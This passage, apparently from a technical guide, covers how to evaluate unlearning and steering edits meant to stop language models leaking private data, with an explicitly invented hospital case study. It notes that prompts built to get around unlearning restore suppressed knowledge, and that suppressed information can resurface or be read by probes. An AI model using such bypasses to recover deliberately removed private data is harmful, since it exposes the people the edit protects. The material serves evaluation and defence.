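A score of 0.988 means that only about one of the 200 words changed. Gradient difference and DPO changed the answers but left the vectors almost intact. This is possible because the model can reduce m_j instead. On ordinary questions, the average activation of ten concept vectors was 2.50 in the original model and 1.42 after DPO. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning raised the DPO model's average to as much as 2.92.

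Needle's low score in the first column means little, because the method is given the same vector that the test inspects. The edited model's answers are more informative. They still overlapped by about half with the old ones, so the model must store a good deal about each concept elsewhere. Hong and colleagues make the same point, and treat changing the vector as a minimum requirement rather than proof of deletion.

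The test has limited use for personal data. It covers only MLPs and only concepts with a clear vector of their own, which a private person's email address is unlikely to have. An intact vector would show that an edit had left something behind, but finding no vector would not show whether the edit had removed the information.

### What else the edit changed

A model that refuses every request never leaks. Under Privacy-Max, the policy that lets an assistant share only the user's name, Kim and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B compare with such a model as follows:

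| | Forbidden requests answered | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing everything | 0% | 100% |
| Policy in the prompt, no edit | 2.35% | 74.12% |
| REPAIR | 1.45% | 32.94% |

A model that refuses every request is useless, but it leaks nothing, so it gets the best possible leakage score. It would also score well on overall accuracy. If 3,451 of the 3,536 test prompts call for a refusal, as the published percentages suggest, refusing everything is right 97.6% of the time. An evaluation therefore needs to report both leakage, as a share of the prompts that call for a refusal, and wrongful refusals, as a share of the prompts that should be answered.

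Editing a fact stored in the weights is most likely to damage similar facts. Patil and colleagues found that after more aggressive edits, rewording the question was less likely to recover the deleted fact, but accuracy changed by 27.8 points on neighbouring facts and by only 4.7 on random ones. A test on random facts alone would have missed most of the harm. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the gradient difference method changed answers about unrelated concepts nearly as much as answers about the target. Their score measures overlap in wording, so some of the changed answers about unrelated concepts may still have been correct. After an edit to Jane Doe's address, the engineer should ask the model about her colleagues' job titles, people with similar names and the company's public contact address.

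*ZeroUnlearn* (2026) uses a typical set of measures: the probability of the old answer for the original and reworded prompts, accuracy on neighbouring facts, and perplexity as a check on fluency. These measures can miss serious damage. In the course project, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests, but one unlearned version refused none. Two others scored about 55% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, yet wrote incoherent text when asked to answer freely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes a model that responded to questions it had been made to forget by repeating words such as "always". An engineer therefore has to read some of the answers, including those to the prompts the edit targets.

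*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) looks for damage that nobody thought to test for. It trains a second language model to write prompts that the unlearned model answers poorly, and a third model judges the answers. A search like this will find weak spots in any model, so evaluators have to run the same prompts on the unedited model before they blame the edit.

Small changes in average accuracy also need an error margin. Suppose that, on 1,000 general questions, the edited model gets 40 wrong that it used to get right, and 35 right that it used to get wrong. Accuracy falls by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 1.2. The edit changed 75 results and could have lowered accuracy by two points.

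### Suppression, erasure and deletion

The tests an edit must pass depend on what its maker claims:

| Claim | What the edit changes | Tests it must pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not reveal the information in use | Activations during generation, or weights | Leakage on new people, wordings and languages, with repeated sampling; damage |
| The direction is gone from this layer | Activations at one or more layers | Fresh linear and nonlinear probes there on new data, compared with an unedited model; fresh probes at later layers if the claim extends to them; damage |
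| The information is gone from the weights | Weights | All of the above at every layer, compared with a model that never saw the data; retraining; damage |

REPAIR and PrivacyScalpel only suppress output. Both change activations while the model runs but leave its weights unchanged, so anyone who runs those weights without the edit gets the original model. For PrivacyScalpel's Gemma model, the leakage rate would return to 5.15%. Suppression can be enough for a company that keeps the model on its own servers and applies the edit to every request, but not for a model whose weights others can download. The engineer has to check that the edit is active in every version of the software, since a faster copy of the model may not include it.

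Saving an edit in the weights does not make it a deletion. The constant shift from Inference-Time Intervention can be stored as a bias, so it survives copying, but the weights that produced the original activations remain. Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also suppress answers without removing the underlying knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues saw personal details resurface after unlearning, and argue that tests of a model's output can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

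Suppression is the right standard for information in the prompt, because the assistant still needs that information for permitted requests. People may have a legal claim to more than suppression when a model has memorised their data. EU data protection law, for example, gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased, though Patil and colleagues note that "deleting" is poorly defined for a language model.

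The strictest definition of removal, which Feng and colleagues call exact unlearning, requires a model equivalent to one trained without the data. Retraining from scratch meets this definition but is usually too expensive. Any edit short of retraining can fail a deletion test, and passing one rules out only the recovery methods used in that test.

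## A worked case from probe to decision

The hospital in this case and its results are invented. The hospital runs an assistant that answers questions about patients, with the patient's record in the prompt. The treating doctor may ask about a patient's HIV status, but the assistant sometimes reveals it to people who have no right to know, such as a billing clerk or a relative. In a test with 1,000 improper requests, each about a different patient, it revealed the status 180 times, or 18%.

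The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. A team trained a probe on each head's output at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the patient is HIV-positive. The team now proposes to add a fixed vector to the outputs of the 20 heads whose probes scored highest, to make the assistant more likely to withhold the patient's status.

### Improper disclosures and a simpler solution

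The hospital has to define improper disclosures before it can count them, because a sentence that correctly answers a doctor may breach privacy if a clerk receives it. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes each disclosure of health information by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information, purpose and consent. It then classifies the disclosure as permitted by US health privacy rules, prohibited by them or outside their scope. If the hospital's privacy officers couldn't agree on such labels, the 18% would have no clear meaning and the project should stop.

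The team may also not need an edit. If the software knows who is asking, it can leave the HIV status out of the prompt for everyone except the treating doctor. However, *Contextual Candour* (2026) raises a general objection to controlling access to sources, which is that a model can infer things that no source states. Here the model might infer the status from a prescription for HIV drugs, which a billing clerk may need to see. The team therefore has a reason to continue with the edit, but it should compare the result with a filter that removes the status and the most obvious clues.

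### From 300 heads to 41

The team validated its probes on 400 prompts about new patients, half of them HIV-positive. If all 1,024 probes had guessed at random, the best would have scored about 58%, and the team would have ended the project if its best score had been near that. Probes on about 300 heads scored above 95%.

However, a classifier given only the words of the prompts reached 93%, because the records of HIV-positive patients mention particular drugs and tests. A head probe with 96% accuracy classifies only 12 more of the 400 prompts correctly. In *False Sense of Security*, similar classifiers recognised malicious prompts with 84% to 100% accuracy.

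The accuracies of the 300 heads are also too close to rank. A head at 97% classifies only four more prompts correctly than one at 96%, so a different set of patients would probably have produced a different top 20. Cai and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads. They probed for five formatting instructions, and for each one between 643 and 745 heads classified all 40 validation examples correctly. Probes on 650 heads perfectly detected the instruction to end every answer with "Hope this helps!", but steering 48 of the top-scoring heads never made the model follow it. The choice of heads can't be the whole explanation, since every other steering method they tried also failed on this instruction.

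So far, the team can claim only that the heads' outputs differ between the two groups of records. It has no good reason to edit the 20 heads it proposed.

To remove the wording cues, the team rewrote the records. It gave both groups the same drugs and had every record report one positive and one negative test, in a sentence such as "The HIV and hepatitis C tests were positive and negative, respectively". The sentence has four versions:

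| Order of the tests | Order of the results | HIV status |
|---|---|---|
| HIV, hepatitis C | positive, negative | Positive |
| HIV, hepatitis C | negative, positive | Negative |
| hepatitis C, HIV | positive, negative | Negative |
| hepatitis C, HIV | negative, positive | Positive |

All four versions contain the same words, so a classifier that counts words can only guess. A linear classifier that counts pairs of neighbouring words does no better, because the pairs show the order of the tests and the order of the results, and each order is equally common in both groups. Working out the status requires matching each test with its result.

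The team retrained all the probes on these records, and 41 heads beat the shuffled-label threshold of about 60%. If none had, the team would have had no evidence for choosing any head.

The team can now say that HIV status is decodable from 41 heads, at least in records written this way. It chose the best 20 for the next test, a number taken from the original proposal. The other 21 heads also carry the information.

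### Whether the model uses the 20 heads

The probes' labels record the patient's status, not whether the assistant revealed it. Even a probe for the right decision would not show whether the model acts on it. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) studied how much models reveal about where a photo was taken, and its method corrected some of their errors. In 53.3% to 66.7% of the corrected cases, a probe could already read the right level of disclosure from the unedited model, even though that model had answered wrongly.

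The place where a probe scores highest may not be the place that matters most. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained Pythia-160M to track how deeply brackets were nested. The probe was most accurate (98.8%) at the last layer, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier. Jiang compared layers rather than heads, and the size of the damage varied widely between training runs.

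The hospital's team therefore ablated its 20 heads together on new prompts, replacing their outputs with averages, and measured the log-probability of a reply that reveals the status. It did the same with 1,000 layer-matched draws. The chosen heads lowered the log-probability more than all but 4 of the draws, which gives

p = (4 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.005

If 200 of the draws had done as well, p would have been about 0.2, and the team should have abandoned these heads no matter how good their probe scores were.

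The result supports the claim that the model relies on these heads more than on other heads in the same layers when it reveals HIV status. It doesn't show that the heads are specific to HIV status, because they may matter just as much when the model reveals a blood type or an allergy. The team would have to repeat the ablation with those items before claiming specificity.

### What the edit achieved

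A model can depend on attention heads that are not good places to steer it. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text. Blocking two of the sets from attending to the image lowered the probability of the right answer, and the drop was 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average for 250 random layer-matched sets. They also tried to change the answer by directing the heads' attention to one part of the image, but at the strength they used, none of the 12 sets performed significantly better than its layer-matched controls.

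The hospital's team had to test the edit itself against controls, even though its heads had passed the ablation test. It ran the edit on the 1,000 improper requests with the chosen heads, with 100 random sets of 20 heads and with 100 layer-matched sets. It computed the vectors for every set in the same way and tuned the strength on separate prompts:

| Heads edited | Improper disclosures | Reduction |
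|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | |
| Random heads, average | 11% | 7 points |
| Layer-matched heads, average | 9% | 9 points |
| Chosen heads | 6% | 12 points |

Editing any 20 heads accounts for 7 points of the 12-point reduction. Choosing the right layers adds 2, and only 3 depend on which heads the team chose within those layers. The layer-matched heads therefore achieved 9 points, or 75% of the full reduction. Kadir and Sonntag found a similar share, 73%, when they steered heads on a collection of image tasks, although they used only one random set for that comparison.

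One random set is too few to compare the chosen heads against. In the test of the 12 sets, the steering scores of single layer-matched sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the same chosen heads could have looked excellent or useless depending on which set was drawn.

With 100 layer-matched sets, the hospital's team can check whether the last 3 percentage points of the drop could be due to chance. If 12 of those sets had also brought disclosure down to 6% or less, p would be 13/101, or about 0.13, and the probes might have contributed nothing beyond the choice of layers. The edit would still have worked, so the team would have reason to drop a claim about the heads but not to stop the project. They would have had reason to stop if disclosure had stayed near 18% with the chosen heads.

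The team can claim that the edit reduced improper disclosure from 18% to 6% on requests like those in the test. The edited model made improper disclosures in 60 of 1,000 requests, which gives a 95% interval of about 4.6% to 7.7%.

### The cost to the treating doctor

The team also tested 1,000 permitted requests from treating doctors. The unedited assistant gave the right status in 96% of cases and the edited one in 91%, so failures rose from 40 to 90.

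Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of request occurs. If the hospital gets 500 requests from doctors and 500 improper requests from others per month, the edit prevents 60 improper disclosures and causes 25 extra failures on doctors' requests. If doctors make 10,000 requests instead, the edit still prevents 60 disclosures but causes 500 extra failures.

The team should count refusals and wrong answers separately. After a refusal, the doctor has to open the record, which takes a minute. But a doctor who is told that an HIV-positive patient is negative may prescribe a drug that interacts dangerously with the patient's treatment. Even a few new errors of this kind would be a good reason to stop the project. Before seeing the results, the hospital should also decide how many extra refusals it can accept, because almost any number looks reasonable next to a 12-point gain.

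Kim and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Gemma-3-4B under the policy that allows sharing preferences. Their edit lowered over-sharing from 38.72% to 10.25% but raised wrongful refusals from 6.30% to 9.66%. Editing more heads to remove the hospital's remaining 6% could increase wrongful refusals further. In Qwen2.5-3B under the strictest policy, wrongful refusals rose sharply once the edit covered more than 20 heads.

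The hospital could avoid most of the edit's drawbacks by switching it off whenever a treating doctor is logged in, but the protection would then depend on the login system. *Contextual Candour* treats verifying a user's role as a separate problem, with its own defences.

### What a fresh probe still reads

The team trained a new probe on the edited model's residual stream, two layers after the last edited head. The probe used the rewritten records, so wording can't explain the result. It still predicted HIV status with 90% accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the record is still in the prompt and the other 1,004 heads can copy information from it.

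If the team had promised to erase the status from the model's activations, the 90% result would have ended the project. The project can continue because the assistant still needs the status to answer the treating doctor. But the team can claim at most a change in what the assistant reveals.

A low score from a linear probe would not have been enough to claim erasure either. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes networks trained in ways that suppressed a feature until linear probes scored close to chance. A more flexible decision-tree probe still detected the feature with an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.93 before suppression. The remaining trace was faint, since adding a little noise reduced this probe to chance as well.

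Removing only the direction that one probe found may leave the information just as easy to detect. In one of Jiang's models, a probe scored 98.7% before the removal, and a new probe scored 98.8% afterwards.

If the assistant had memorised patients' records, a claim to have deleted them would need stronger tests. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an edit to a model's weights that suppressed a memorised secret, but one step of training on the secret brought it back. A probe could read the secret perfectly from the edited model even before that step, which suggests that the training recovered the secret rather than teaching it anew.

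### What the team may report

An accurate report to the hospital would be short:

- In a test with 1,000 improper requests, the edit reduced disclosure of HIV status from 18% to 6%.
- Correct answers to treating doctors fell from 96% to 91%.
- The same edit on other heads in the same layers reduced improper disclosure to 9% on average.

The team should not claim that it located HIV status in 20 heads, because another 21 heads also carried the information, editing other heads gave most of the benefit, and a probe could still recover the status after the edit. Nor should it claim that it deleted the status, because the edit changed neither the record in the prompt nor the model's weights.

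The hospital could reasonably use the edit as an additional safeguard, but it should not rely on the edit alone, because about one improper request in 17 still succeeds. If the filter leaks less than the edit and hinders doctors about as much, the hospital should use the filter, and it should add the edit only if the two together do better than the filter alone.

The table lists the checks in order. Each claim applies only to the kinds of prompt in the test.

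| Check | Failure it catches | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed labels for permitted and improper disclosure | A leakage rate with no clear meaning | The test measures the behaviour the hospital wants to stop |
| Shuffled-label threshold for the whole search | A lucky score among 1,024 probes | The score is unlikely to be chance |
| Text-only classifier and matched wording | A probe that detects drug names or phrasing | The information is decodable from the head beyond those cues |
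| Joint ablation, compared with layer-matched draws | Information that the model doesn't use, or an effect that any heads in those layers would have | The model relies on these heads more than on others in the same layers |
| The same ablation for other items in the record | Heads that matter for every kind of answer | The heads matter more for this item than for the others tested |
| The edit on new improper requests | An edit that leaves behaviour unchanged | The edit reduces disclosure by the measured amount |
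| The same edit on many random and layer-matched sets | A benefit that has little to do with the chosen heads | A stated part of the reduction depends on the choice |
| Permitted requests, with refusals and wrong answers counted separately | An assistant that leaks less because it answers less, or answers falsely | The reduction comes at a stated cost |
| Fresh linear and nonlinear probes at later layers | Information that the edit bypassed or only hid | If they all fail, these probes can't read the information there |
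| For memorised data, retraining and comparison with a model that never saw the data | Information that can return | If nothing returns, the edit withstood the recovery methods tested |
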